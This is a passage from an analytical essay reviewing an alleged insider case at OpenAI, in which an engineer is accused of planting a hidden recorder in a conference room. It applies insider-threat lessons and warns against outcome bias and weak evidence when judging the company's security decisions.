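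Other lessons apply more directly to a hidden recorder. Bunn and Sagan warn organisations against assuming that serious insider threats exist only elsewhere, trusting background checks to solve the problem, or relying on any single protective measure. They also note that insiders may know how the security works and how to get around it. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan, he researched the recorder through an account that wasn't his own and encrypted what it stored, so monitoring his work account more closely would not have revealed either.

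Like other collections of known cases, the guide has no comparison group, so it can't show how much each mistake raises the risk. That matters less for advice that is easy to follow, such as combining a lock with a camera, than for advice that could harm innocent people. For example, a company that treated having foreign relatives as a "red flag" would need much better evidence than a list of past cases.

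### Judging the decisions

The public evidence gives little reason to blame an analyst at OpenAI for not suspecting Alfozan before 30 September, because the signs the company could see were weak and probably common, and it had no access to the strong ones. A reviewer would do better to ask how an engineer with no right to be in the room allegedly got in, and why the room had no camera. If someone was recording meetings throughout September, the reviewer should also ask how often staff swept the rooms and whether an earlier sweep had missed something.

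OpenAI's decisions after 30 September need the same scrutiny, even though they seem to have turned out well. The company contacted the FBI and put a camera in the room, and the camera recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. He was arrested three days before his flight. If he had left the country on 4 October, people would now be asking why nobody had stopped him sooner. Outcome bias can make a decision look better or worse than it was. To judge whether OpenAI decided well or was lucky, a reviewer would have to find out when it had identified him and what it then knew about his travel plans.

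A jury may also acquit Alfozan, so the review should state which allegations each conclusion depends on. An acquittal might undermine the conclusion that his questions to the internal tool were an early warning, but the conference room would still have needed a better lock, because somebody put a recorder there.
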